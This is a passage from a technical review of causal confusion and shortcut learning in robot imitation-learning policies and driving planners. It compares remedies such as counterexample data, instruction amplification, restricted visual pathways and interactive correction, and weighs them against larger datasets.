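A policy can fail in a changed scene because it relied on a cue that no longer goes with the right action. It can also fail because its image-processing network works poorly on pictures unlike its training data, even though the policy was relying on the right objects. The second kind of failure is ordinary distribution shift and can happen without causal confusion.

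Most LIBERO-CF tasks can distinguish a failure to follow the instruction from a failure caused by unfamiliar images. In 35 of the 50 tasks, the instruction changes but the scene is a familiar one from LIBERO, so unfamiliar images are an unlikely reason for picking up the wrong object. The other 15 tasks involve objects that the models never saw during fine-tuning, so a failure there could have either cause. The robot's behaviour also helps to identify the cause, since a robot that smoothly completes the practised task has recognised the scene and can control its arm.

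Lack of practice with the requested object could still explain part of the failure. Fang and colleagues checked this by removing the practised object from one suite and keeping the new instructions. Averaged over the three models, the robot then touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%, and completed the task in 40%, up from 20%. Removing an object makes the scene slightly less familiar, which should lower performance if anything, so the practised object must have been drawing the arm away. The 60% of runs that still failed probably include many in which the model lacked the skill.

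*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions in the Goal suite often made the policy perform a different demonstrated task. A readout of the network's internal features identified the task the robot performed in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for a readout based on surface wording. When the researchers moved an object that the policy had wrongly chosen, the arm followed it to its new position, so the policy was using its cameras to guide the movement while pursuing the wrong target.

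The failures under new camera viewpoints seem to come more from unfamiliar images. OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% under new viewpoints with a wrist camera and 10.4% with the outside camera alone, presumably because the wrist view stays much the same when the outside camera moves. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 simulated runs with varied conditions, its success under new viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

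The same training raised the success rate on new starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Starting poses may be harder because they change the joint readings as well as the images.

### Relying on the robot's own joint readings

Joint readings, or the gripper position calculated from them, give a policy the exact position of its arm, but the policy can also learn to rely on them instead of on camera images. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* with a robot that puts a pen into a holder. They recorded 300 demonstrations with the table at a height of 80 cm, fine-tuned π0 on them, and then tested it at other heights.

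| Version of the policy | Table at 80 cm | Table at 72 cm | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the position reading | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Reading shifted to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Random noise added to the height reading | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| No reading | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| No reading, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

If the gripper is 95 cm above the floor, it is 15 cm above the table in the demonstrations but only 5 cm above a table that is 90 cm high. A policy that relies on the gripper's height above the floor will move down too far. Subtracting 10 cm from the height reading restores the relationship it had in the demonstrations to the gripper's height above the table.

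The second row reports something close to a clean intervention. The researchers changed the reading by hand and left the images unchanged, and success rose from 0 to 30 out of 30. Unfamiliar images therefore can't have been the main problem at the new heights.

Removing the reading works only if the policy predicts movements of the gripper relative to its current position and the cameras show everything the task requires. All the policies that predicted absolute positions or joint angles failed at new heights. At a table height of 100 cm, the policy without the reading failed every time with an overhead camera and succeeded every time without one, because the table's height changed the overhead view but not the wrist views.

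Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an image-only policy may need more training when the background changes. On LIBERO, π0 scored 93.8% with the reading and 94.5% without it, so a standard benchmark score would not have shown how much the policy depended on the reading.

Other researchers have found that joint readings help. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that the effect depends on the phase of the task. In simulation, they had a policy that used only images carry out an assembly task, but for ten time steps they replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received joint readings. The replacement did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly lowered success when the arm had to locate its next target.

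Their explanation is that joint readings are simple numbers that reduce the training error quickly, leaving little error to train the part of the network that processes images. Their remedy estimates the probability $\rho$ that each moment is a transition between movements and multiplies the training updates for the part that processes joint readings by $\lambda(1-\rho)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, those updates are a fifth of their normal size. Policies trained this way outperformed policies that used only images. All the tests began with the gripper in the same place, which may make joint readings unusually good predictors of the next action.

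### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues' remedy for ignored instructions works while the robot is acting. Like CofactVLA, it compares the actions computed with and without the instruction, and it then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{images}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{images+words}} - a_{\text{images}})$$

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the right given only the images, and 2 cm to the right given the instruction as well. With $\omega = 1.5$, the result is $10 + 1.5 \times (2 - 10) = -2$, a movement of 2 cm to the left.

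On LIBERO-CF, a version of the method that used a separately trained network for the images-only action raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced the share of runs that completed the practised task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The method is therefore better at stopping the wrong behaviour than at producing the right one, and Fang and colleagues say that it can't create a skill the policy lacks.

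They also tried blanking the instruction at random during training. In one suite, the robot then touched the requested object in 9.5% of runs, down from 39.3%. Unlike hiding the past path in ChauffeurNet, which removed a shortcut from some examples, hiding the instruction removes the true cause and trains the policy to act without it.

### Adding examples that contradict the cue

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data to target three shortcuts in π0.5. The policy may go for whatever object is most prominent in the wrist camera, pick up a bowl when told to push it because it has never done anything else with bowls, or lift the arm after the gripper has closed on nothing.

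Let $d$ be a decision, $s$ the shortcut and $e$ the evidence the policy should use. The information that the evidence adds once the shortcut is known is

$$I(d; e \mid s) = I(d; e) - \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the information about the decision that the two share. If the requested object is always the one filling the wrist view, the instruction adds nothing. If two objects are equally prominent and equally likely to be the target, it adds one bit, so the policy has to use it.

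PerturBot inserts pictures of extra objects into the wrist view, away from the path of the grasp so that the recorded action stays correct. It also rewrites instructions in more detail, for example by naming a mug's colour and position. Such edits can't help with the third shortcut, because a lift always follows a grasp in successful demonstrations and there is no decision to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore add segments of random and failed movement, with labels that describe what the robot did. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl might supply a segment labelled "move the empty gripper left and open it".

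The policies were tested on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 fixed layouts. Separate sets of 50 trials measured how often a distractor near the wrist camera diverted the arm and how often the robot lifted after an empty grasp.

| Training | Success | Diverted by distractor | Lifted after empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
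| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Image noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Extra objects in the wrist view only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Without the wrist camera, the robot was rarely diverted, but in trials that changed which object the instruction named, it chose the right one only 48% of the time, compared with 90% under the full method. Where the extra objects go also matters. When the researchers placed them anywhere in the wrist view, including on the path of the grasp, success was 40%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

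The combined gain is larger than chance would explain, but the gain from any single change is not. The uncertainties are about 14 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 10 for the full method. Liu and colleagues also warn that relabelled failures don't teach the robot to recover unless someone has recorded a recovery. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, training on clean scenes and testing on randomised ones gave 58.2%, compared with 46.0% for π0.5. The π0.5 figure appears to come from another group's training run, so different training recipes may explain some of the gap.

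The same researchers propose an offline score for dependence on shortcuts. It pairs edits that should leave the action unchanged, such as adding a distractor, with edits that should change it, such as naming another object. $R$ is the average unwanted change relative to the size of the action, and $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes. The score is

$$\text{GF} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

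A policy that ignores an input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. With $R = 0.2$ and $S = 0.6$, the score is 0.69. Across 36 trained networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in the shortcut trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Calculating the score requires expert recordings of the correct action for each edit that should change the action.

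### Narrowing the path from images to actions

Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, change how the network learns to use images. Their method, latent interface training, has two stages. In the first, the part of the network that generates actions trains without images. It receives the instruction, the robot's state and the position the gripper will reach at the end of the action chunk, so it learns how to get to a given position without influence from visual cues.

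The second stage adds images, which reach the action generator only through 100 learned vectors. These vectors are also trained to predict the gripper's final position, which encourages them to keep spatial information. The loss is the usual action loss plus 0.3 times the error of that prediction. When the robot acts, it no longer needs the final position as an input.

Lin and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. All four models trained only on the original LIBERO demonstrations.

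| Model | LIBERO-Plus, ordinary training | LIBERO-Plus, new method | Change with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.0% | 79.7% | +19.4 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 63.6% | 71.9% | −2.1 points |
| FAST-WAM | 51.4% | 60.6% | +0.7 points |
| ImageWAM | 83.0% | 86.9% | −0.9 points |

Scores on the original LIBERO stayed the same or rose slightly. Most models gained mainly on tests with changes such as image noise and camera viewpoint, and three of the four improved little or not at all on reworded instructions. The π0.5 baseline is weaker than published versions because the researchers started every action generator from random weights to avoid inheriting shortcuts.

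Restricting the visual path appears to matter. When MolmoAct2's action generator also received the image features directly, the model's LIBERO score stayed at about 94%, but its LIBERO-Plus score fell from 71.9% to 67.7%. Leaving out either the first stage or the position prediction lowered the score by three to four points.

In three real-robot tasks, the new method raised success from 53.3% to 70.0% under new lighting, from 30.0% to 46.7% with only the top camera, and from 50.0% to 63.3% with distractors. Each policy had 30 trials per condition. In every condition, one task gained more successes than the three tasks did in total. With distractors, for example, successes at moving an egg from a pan to a bowl rose from 2 to 9 out of 10, while the other two tasks together lost three successes.

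Lin and colleagues also show examples in which they changed the instructed goal but not the scene. The ordinary policy continued towards the old goal, and the new policy turned towards the new goal. They report success rates for LIBERO-CF but not for these examples, so the evidence that the method makes policies follow instructions is weaker than the evidence that it makes them robust to new images.

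### When current policies do follow instructions

Policies follow the instruction more reliably when the scene doesn't reveal the task. In the LIBERO Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded in 98% of runs when given the instruction. In Liu and colleagues' training data, each layout combined six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items, so scenes rarely repeated. Even the ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 chose the named object in 88% of trials where the instruction was changed, although a distractor near the wrist camera could still divert it.

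Starting several tasks from the same scene does not always make a policy follow its instructions. In a pilot experiment in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a real robot had six tasks that all began with the same arrangement of four objects. The baseline policy, which kept its pretrained language model frozen, made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. A new way of connecting the language model's features to the actions raised success to 50% with the usual instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

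A few demonstrations of the alternative tasks can help a lot. In four of Fang and colleagues' real-robot tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the requested task, 8 with one and 22 with two. Their method of amplifying the words raised these figures to 8, 20 and 30. Pretraining also helps somewhat, since the same model succeeded in 50% and 60% of trials with two objects it had not seen during fine-tuning.

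Sometimes rewording the instruction is enough to improve a policy's choice of object. *VLA Grounder* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the command before a frozen VLA receives it. With three objects in front of a real arm, the gripper reached the requested one in 26 of 50 trials with the original instruction and 38 of 50 with the rewritten one. The policy could already reach those objects, but the original wording did not reliably lead it to the right one.

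Policies do badly when no action would satisfy the request. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), VLAs train only on successful demonstrations and so never learn to do nothing. If the requested object is missing, they pick up something else or knock over what is there.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) also separates following instructions about what to do from following instructions about how to do it. It proposes rerunning a failed attempt with a spoken-style correction, with the opposite correction, and with no correction. If the opposite correction helps as much as the right one, the policy isn't using the correction's content. Most training data give the robot one sentence for a whole task while its actions change from moment to moment, so a policy has little chance to learn what a correction such as "a little further left" means.

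## Whether larger and more diverse demonstration datasets cure the problem

Two demonstrations of each alternative task made π0.5 much better at following a changed instruction, which suggests that a much larger dataset might remove shortcuts altogether. The argument for scale is that a large and varied collection will include occasions when the misleading cue and the true cause do not occur together, as well as recoveries from mistakes. Liu and colleagues object that more recordings of the same kind repeat the same correlation, though their objection is partly about a different kind of extra data. Codevilla and colleagues' results seem to support the objection, since in some conditions their cars got stuck more often after training on more data.

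### Ten times the data or fifty counterexamples

Suppose an operator teaches a robot to put red cups on a shelf and blue cups in a sink. In 990 of 1,000 recordings, red cups stand on the left of the table and blue cups on the right. The policy could choose the destination by colour, as the operator does, or by side. The camera makes colours hard to judge, so a policy that goes by colour is wrong 3% of the time.

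| Training recordings | Errors when going by side | Errors when going by colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 10 (1.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| 10,000 ordinary | 100 (1.0%) | 300 (3.0%) |
| 1,000 ordinary and 50 with the sides swapped | 60 (5.7%) | about 32 (3.0%) |
| 10,000 ordinary and 50 with the sides swapped | 150 (1.5%) | about 302 (3.0%) |

Ten times the data gives a more precise estimate of each error rate but doesn't change the rates themselves, so training still favours the side of the table. Using both cues doesn't help, because when colour and side disagree in the ordinary recordings, the side is right about three times out of four, and the best predictor always goes by side. With 50 swapped cups among 1,050 recordings, colour is right in about two thirds of the disagreements, so the best predictor goes by colour. In a kitchen where cups stand anywhere, a policy that goes by side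 would be wrong half the time.

The last row shows that the proportion of counterexamples matters, not just their number. In this example, it takes 21 recordings with swapped cups to correct the shortcut when there are 1,000 ordinary recordings, but 207 when there are 10,000. A team that corrects a shortcut with a few counterexamples and then adds many ordinary recordings could therefore bring the shortcut back, unless it also gives the counterexamples more weight.

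Ordinary data could still help by making the policy better at judging colour. If its colour errors fell below 1%, relying on colour would give a lower error than relying on the previous action, even if the data contained no counterexamples. This may partly explain why some of de Haan and colleagues' networks overcame the misleading previous action when trained on more demonstrations.

### Joining many small collections

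A dataset can also contain a correlation that is absent from each of its parts. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open-source robot dataset, combines more than a million recordings from separate collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this dataset. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke, a task found only in another collection.

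Xing and colleagues used pretrained image networks to compare the first camera image of every recording in 27 of the collections. Images within a collection were much more alike than those in the datasets used to train general vision models. This was true even of DROID, a newer collection designed for variety. The collections also formed separate clusters with little overlap, so the background or camera angle could reveal which collection a recording came from.

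Combining demonstration collections can create a shortcut. Suppose two equally large collections have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and every task within each collection appears equally often from every viewpoint. Within either collection, the viewpoint gives no information about the task. In the combined data, it identifies the collection and rules out all the tasks in the other one, which provides exactly one bit of information about the task.

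Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues divide the information they share, $I(u,v)$, by the average of their entropies and show that

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

Here $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the entropies of the task and the viewpoint in each of the two collections. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, the sum is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, the sum is 8 and the result is one third.

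The shared information is one bit in both cases. More variety within the collections makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to learn, but the viewpoint still rules out half the tasks. Removing the bit requires the collections to share tasks or viewpoints. The paper also gives an upper limit on the shared information, and this limit falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

Xing and colleagues tested this in the LIBERO simulator. Their training data paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, and they evaluated the policies on the opposite pairings. They trained a diffusion policy and a small vision-language-action model from scratch and fine-tuned π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets.

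All three policies depended less on the viewpoint when each of the two collections covered a wider range of viewpoints or when their ranges were closer together. Some policies went from never succeeding on the new pairings to sometimes succeeding. More object positions per collection also helped the two models that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy, which received none.

More variety in the demonstrations hurt performance when it was tied to the task. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. A small vision-language-action model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint then fell to zero. Counting viewpoints alone would have made this dataset look better than the one with 2 viewpoints.

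They then repeated the experiment on a real arm with π0. The original data showed each of two objects from only one of two cameras, and the test swapped the cameras. The shortcut score is a human judgement of how much the robot acted on the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
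| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images of each recording from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Recordings of the third object showed that the viewpoint doesn't always determine the task, though they didn't show either original object from a new angle. If the third object made up half of the recordings, the viewpoint would still carry half a bit of information about the task. Yet the policy stopped using the shortcut, so it may be enough to weaken a correlation without removing it. The test is small, with one arm and three objects.

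Generated images are cheaper than new recordings, but they can contain errors. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues swapped objects between existing images, which reduced reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it. They also point out that two leading robot models, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, were trained largely without Open X-Embodiment and instead used data that varied chosen factors and held others fixed. This fits their argument, although those models differ from others in many ways besides their data.

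### More rooms or more repetitions

The case for larger datasets is strongest when the extra data come from new places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials with real robots. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 environments. They tested each policy with objects or in places that were not in its training data. Testers scored each step of the task, and the scores were normalized to between 0 and 1.

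With demonstrations of only eight objects in one environment, the policies scored more than 0.8 on new objects, and with 32 objects they scored more than 0.9. The gap to a perfect score of 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of objects, environments, or object-environment pairs, so each doubling reduced the gap by about the same proportion.

Collecting more demonstrations in the same environments with the same objects soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. In a larger dataset of 16 environments with four objects each, training on 800 demonstrations worked about as well as training on all of the more than 6,400 available.

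The researchers tested the recommendation on two new tasks, recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, the resulting policies folded towels in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%. Four people collected the data in one afternoon.

A policy that depended on the appearance of one room would probably have failed in a new one, so these results are good indirect evidence that demonstrations from varied places remove that kind of shortcut. But each policy learned only one task, so the tests couldn't show whether a policy trained on several tasks would ignore its instructions.

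More diverse demonstrations also break a correlation only if they vary the factors that produce it. A robot like those Zhang and An tested could still use elapsed time to measure its progress if its demonstrations showed the same task done at the same steady pace in 32 kitchens.

### What thousands of hours do for driving planners

Driving companies can collect far more data than most robot laboratories. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained planners on 16 to 8,192 hours of recorded driving, doubling the amount each time. Each planner received camera images, the next manoeuvre, and the car's speed, acceleration and jerk. The researchers left out the car's past path because it can reveal too much about its future path.

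The open-loop error three seconds ahead kept falling, to 0.91 m with the largest dataset, but further improvement required more and more data. The fitted curve suggests that reducing the error by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours of driving.

They then tested the planners in closed loop in a realistic simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance a car drove before leaving the road increased until the planner had 256 hours of training data, then stayed at about 1 km through a further 32-fold increase in data. Neither a larger planning network nor image changes meant to make the recordings look more like the simulator removed the plateau.

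Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, because recordings of people who keep to their lane rarely show how to return to it. They recommend adding recoveries to the data, for example with DAgger. The result doesn't show that the planner relied on the wrong cue, and two highway scenarios are too few to say how the same planners would perform in a city.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a planner on up to 4 million driving demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. It received camera and laser data from the last two seconds, along with the car's own motion. The planner's open-loop error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so ten times the data reduced the error by about 35%.

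In simulations rebuilt from 100 recorded scenes, route following and progress improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to limitations of imitation learning such as causal confusion, though they didn't test that explanation. Their open-loop and closed-loop tests also used different scenes, so the results aren't fully comparable.

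Adding examples of rare situations helped much more. For one type of merge onto a main road, the number of examples rose from 643 to 2,569 while the whole dataset stayed at 2 million demonstrations. The average open-loop error for that situation fell from 0.786 to 0.593, or about 25%. If the overall power law held for this situation too, a similar reduction through general growth would require quadrupling the whole dataset, which means adding 6 million demonstrations rather than 1,926 targeted ones.

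Enlarging the dataset helped with driving situations missing from it. Zheng and colleagues left two of their 23 scenario types out of training: passing obstacles at highway speed and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the planner's error was larger in those scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the planner did better on highway obstacles than on some familiar scenarios, presumably by combining fast driving and steering around obstacles, which it had learned separately. These results cover only open-loop error, so they don't show that the planner could drive safely in the new scenarios.

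### Measuring shortcuts as the dataset grows

A policy trained on more demonstrations can score better and still rely on a shortcut. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of ordinary fine-tuning and PerturBot with different numbers of demonstrations, again measuring how often the policy succeeded, was diverted by a distractor, or lifted after an empty grasp.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Diverted, ordinary | Empty lift, ordinary | Success, PerturBot | Diverted, PerturBot | Empty lift, PerturBot |
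|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% | 66% | 28% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% | 96% | 14% | 18% |

Training on eight times as many ordinary demonstrations raised success by 18 points but reduced diversions by only 8 points and empty lifts by 6. The diversion rate fell by about 2.6 points per doubling of the data. At that pace, ordinary fine-tuning would need about 18 more doublings, or some 200,000 times more data, to match the 20% diversion rate that PerturBot reached with 500 demonstrations, though the trend is unlikely to stay linear for that long.

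The same scene rarely appeared twice in these demonstrations, but reaching for an object always makes it prominent in the wrist camera, whatever the object is. The shortcut was therefore right in every successful recording, and adding new objects could not produce a counterexample.

More data helped PerturBot much more. Its success rose by 48 points over the same eightfold increase, and both shortcuts became much weaker. With 125 demonstrations, PerturBot did as well as ordinary fine-tuning did with 1,000. But it also used random and failed movements, so this comparison understates how much recorded data it needed.

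To test whether the kind of extra data mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced the random and failed movements with successful demonstrations of the same total length. The arm still lifted after 80% of empty grasps, compared with 60% when the extra data was random movements alone, 52% when it was failed attempts alone, and 44% when it was both.

All networks in the size comparison trained for the same number of steps, so those with more demonstrations saw each one fewer times. Longer training might have increased the benefit of ordinary data. The experiments also used only one robot and were run by the group that developed PerturBot, but they measured reliance on shortcuts directly, which the larger scaling studies don't.

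### Choosing which examples to add

In the cup example, the person who adds swapped cups must already know that the side of the table is misleading. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, try to find useful examples from the policy's own reactions. They train a policy on clean demonstrations, then alter its camera images in ways that leave the correct action unchanged, such as changing the lighting, background or surfaces, or adding objects. If the policy's action changes anyway, the alteration has exposed a weakness.

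They call the average change action drift. For each moment $t$ in a recording, $a_t^c$ is the action the policy predicts from the clean image and $a_t^n$ the one it predicts from the altered image, with each part of the action rescaled so that large movements don't dominate. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of sampled moments, the drift is

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \lVert a_t^n - a_t^c \rVert$$

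Measuring drift requires no trials with the robot, only two predictions for each moment. Across the types of alteration, drift predicted failure well, with rank correlations of 0.95 in one simulated task and 0.88 in another. But adding the examples with the largest drift to the dataset can waste effort, because many of them may involve the same mistake. If a hundred altered images shift the arm's predicted movement to the left and five shift it upwards, the twenty with the largest drift may all be leftward shifts.

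The method therefore describes how each altered example changes the action and chooses a small set that covers the different kinds of change. It pairs those altered images with the expert's original actions, then fine-tunes the policy on these pairs and the clean demonstrations. The table gives average success over 22 altered conditions, ranging from mild to severe. Each policy received 20 added examples for handing a cube from one arm to the other and 30 for stacking cubes.

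| Examples added | Handing over a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Chosen at random | 56% | 60% |
| Largest drift | 74% | 63% |
| Varied kinds of drift | 96% | 76% |
| Much larger number, chosen at random | 100% | 89% |

Before the repair, the policies had succeeded in 96% and 90% of trials under clean conditions, so they had learned the tasks but not how to ignore the surroundings. On the handover task, it took 100 to 500 randomly selected examples to match the best small set. Even with that small set, the policy succeeded in only 53% of trials under its worst condition.

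D'urso and colleagues averaged three training runs and don't claim statistical significance. Their best method differed slightly between the tasks, because only the stacking version gave extra weight to high drift. The clean demonstrations never varied the surroundings, so some failures may have come from unfamiliar images rather than a misleading correlation, as with the extra cubes in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

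Drift also can't distinguish a robust policy from one that ignores its cameras, since both would keep the same action when the image changes. Liu and colleagues' score avoids this by also measuring whether the action changes when it should. Someone still has to decide which alterations leave the correct action unchanged, because a cloth under a cube may be harmless in one task and make the cube harder to grip in another.

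Random data worked better when the test included changes that the selected examples weren't chosen to cover. With new colours, shadow angles and distractors, the selected examples still helped on the handover task but helped less on the stacking task, and the policies trained on many random examples did best. A small, targeted set can fix only the weaknesses that appear among the alterations someone thought to generate.

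## Whether the problem can be fixed without letting the policy act

D'urso and colleagues looked for a policy's weaknesses by altering recorded images, and their small repair sets covered only the alterations that someone had thought of. Letting a policy act also exposes weaknesses that nobody predicted. In practice, the accounts differ most on whether engineers can do without letting the policy act.

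### The argument that interaction is necessary

Swamy and colleagues argue that interaction with the environment, meaning on-policy training with or without an expert who answers queries, is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. They make this argument against the offline remedies of Wen, Chuang and their colleagues. They think it is hard to give such remedies strong guarantees, or to argue that gains in a simulator would carry over to real machines.

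Interaction is sufficient only if the history eventually reveals the context, the policy can use it, and the expert can recover from any mistake with a limited loss of reward. Runs must also be long, because the theorem is about average reward per step. If a learner needs 50 steps to work out a target speed and loses one point at each, the loss averages 0.5 points per step in a run of 100 steps and 0.05 in a run of 1,000. The guarantee is of little use for a task that lasts a few seconds, or one in which the first mistake is a collision.

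The claim that interaction is necessary rests on the cliff example, in which a policy does badly even though its error on recordings falls to zero. This shows that low error on recordings can't guarantee good behaviour, but not that every method that uses only recordings will fail. In a bandit problem from the work that makes the claim, the learner that reasoned as if from recordings matched the expert for some combinations of error rates. Foster and colleagues also proved that plain cloning does well when the expert is deterministic and the network can represent the expert's policy.

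In the bandit, the two learners differ by one factor in Bayes' rule. A designer who knew the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback could remove that factor without pulling an arm. Designers of real systems rarely know how the world responds in each hidden context, so the learner has to find out by acting.

Spencer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, take a middle position. They speculate that, given enough data, recorded demonstrations and a simulator would usually suffice without an expert to answer queries.

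### The reply from researchers who use only recordings

Some methods that train on recordings have improved performance in tests. In dense NoCrash traffic, priming and residual prediction completed more trips than DAgger did with 150,000 expert labels. Sobol Mark and colleagues raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 12.8% with plain history to 53.6% with keyframes, without collecting extra demonstrations.

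*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* tests a remedy that needs even fewer resources, which is to train one network on a mixture of short and long histories. The researchers suspect that policies with long histories overfit when data are scarce and then drift further from the demonstrations. They included short histories to limit overfitting and long ones to keep memory available. With half of their demonstrations, the long-history policies did as well as the best short-history policy, so the method removed the harm from a long history but didn't show a benefit.

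None of these methods comes with a guarantee, and the extra loss meant to teach a robot to count button presses made it much worse at the task. But the theory leaves out the practical drawbacks of interaction. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the safety risks and expense of training a driving policy on real roads prohibitive.

### Which false cues practice exposes

Letting a policy act helps against a false cue only if acting breaks the link between the cue and the right action. Acting does this for the previous action, which predicts the right action when an expert chose it but does so much less well once the policy has chosen it. It does not do this for the compass in Tagor and colleagues' mazes, because the ant's actions have no effect on the wind. Learners that practised with the compass did about as well as the others until the wind pattern changed, so practice did not teach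 them to ignore it. Likewise, practising with only one instruction per scene would not teach a robot to use the instruction.

Interaction may help little even when the cue is the previous action. In the NoCrash comparison with a speed reading, DAgger only slightly improved the seven-frame policy, and a cloned policy that saw only the latest frame still completed more trips.

### A human who takes over

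A robot's operator often watches the policy and takes control when something goes wrong, instead of labelling every state as in DAgger. *RoboCopilot* (2025) tests a version of this on Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Training starts with ten demonstrations and then adds only runs with corrections. With the same number of recordings, the resulting policies succeeded much more often than policies cloned from ordinary demonstrations.

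The researchers also trained policies from scratch on the data this process had collected. In almost all cases, these did much better than the policy that had kept learning during collection. In the simulated tests, a trained policy took the human's place. It couldn't seek out the robot's weak points or demonstrate skilled corrections, so the results may understate what a person would add.

Matching the number of recordings makes this comparison fairer than most, but the comparison doesn't show why the corrected runs helped. Takeovers may provide much less evidence against copying than full DAgger does. In the red-light recording, the expert switches from brake to throttle after 60 of the 100 steps, so copying the previous action is wrong only once. If the copycat policy drives instead and brakes for all 100 steps, a DAgger expert would label the last 40 "throttle", and copying would be wrong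 on all 40. An operator who takes over five steps after the light changes would record 35 steps of throttle, and copying would be wrong only on the first.

| Training data | Predictions | Errors when copying |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's recording | 99 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Recording and DAgger labels | 198 | 41 (20.7%) |
| Recording and takeover | 134 | 2 (1.5%) |

After the operator's first action, the previous action is the operator's own, so copying it works again. A policy that obeys the light but makes a mistake 3% of the time would have a lower error than a copying policy on the DAgger data but a higher error on the takeover data. Engineers could reduce this problem by also labelling the five steps before the takeover, or by giving more weight to the moment of takeover.

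### Recording recoveries on purpose

Engineers can also cause failures deliberately and record how to correct them. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *RePO-VLA* to fine-tune π0.5. In simulation, a program spoiled grasps, for example by closing the gripper too early, and a planner with full knowledge of the scene corrected them, producing 6,392 recoveries. On a real two-armed robot, people set up the bad states by hand and guided the robot back by remote control, 50 times per task.

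Each recording contains a mistake followed by its repair, so cloning all of it also teaches the mistake. The first training stage therefore keeps only the repair and treats it as a separate episode. The second stage uses the whole recordings, along with failed runs, and gives the policy an extra input between 0 and 1 that rates each moment. Successful and corrective movements get a 1, and movements that led into trouble get a 0. Moments in a run that ended in failure get

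$$v_t = V\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

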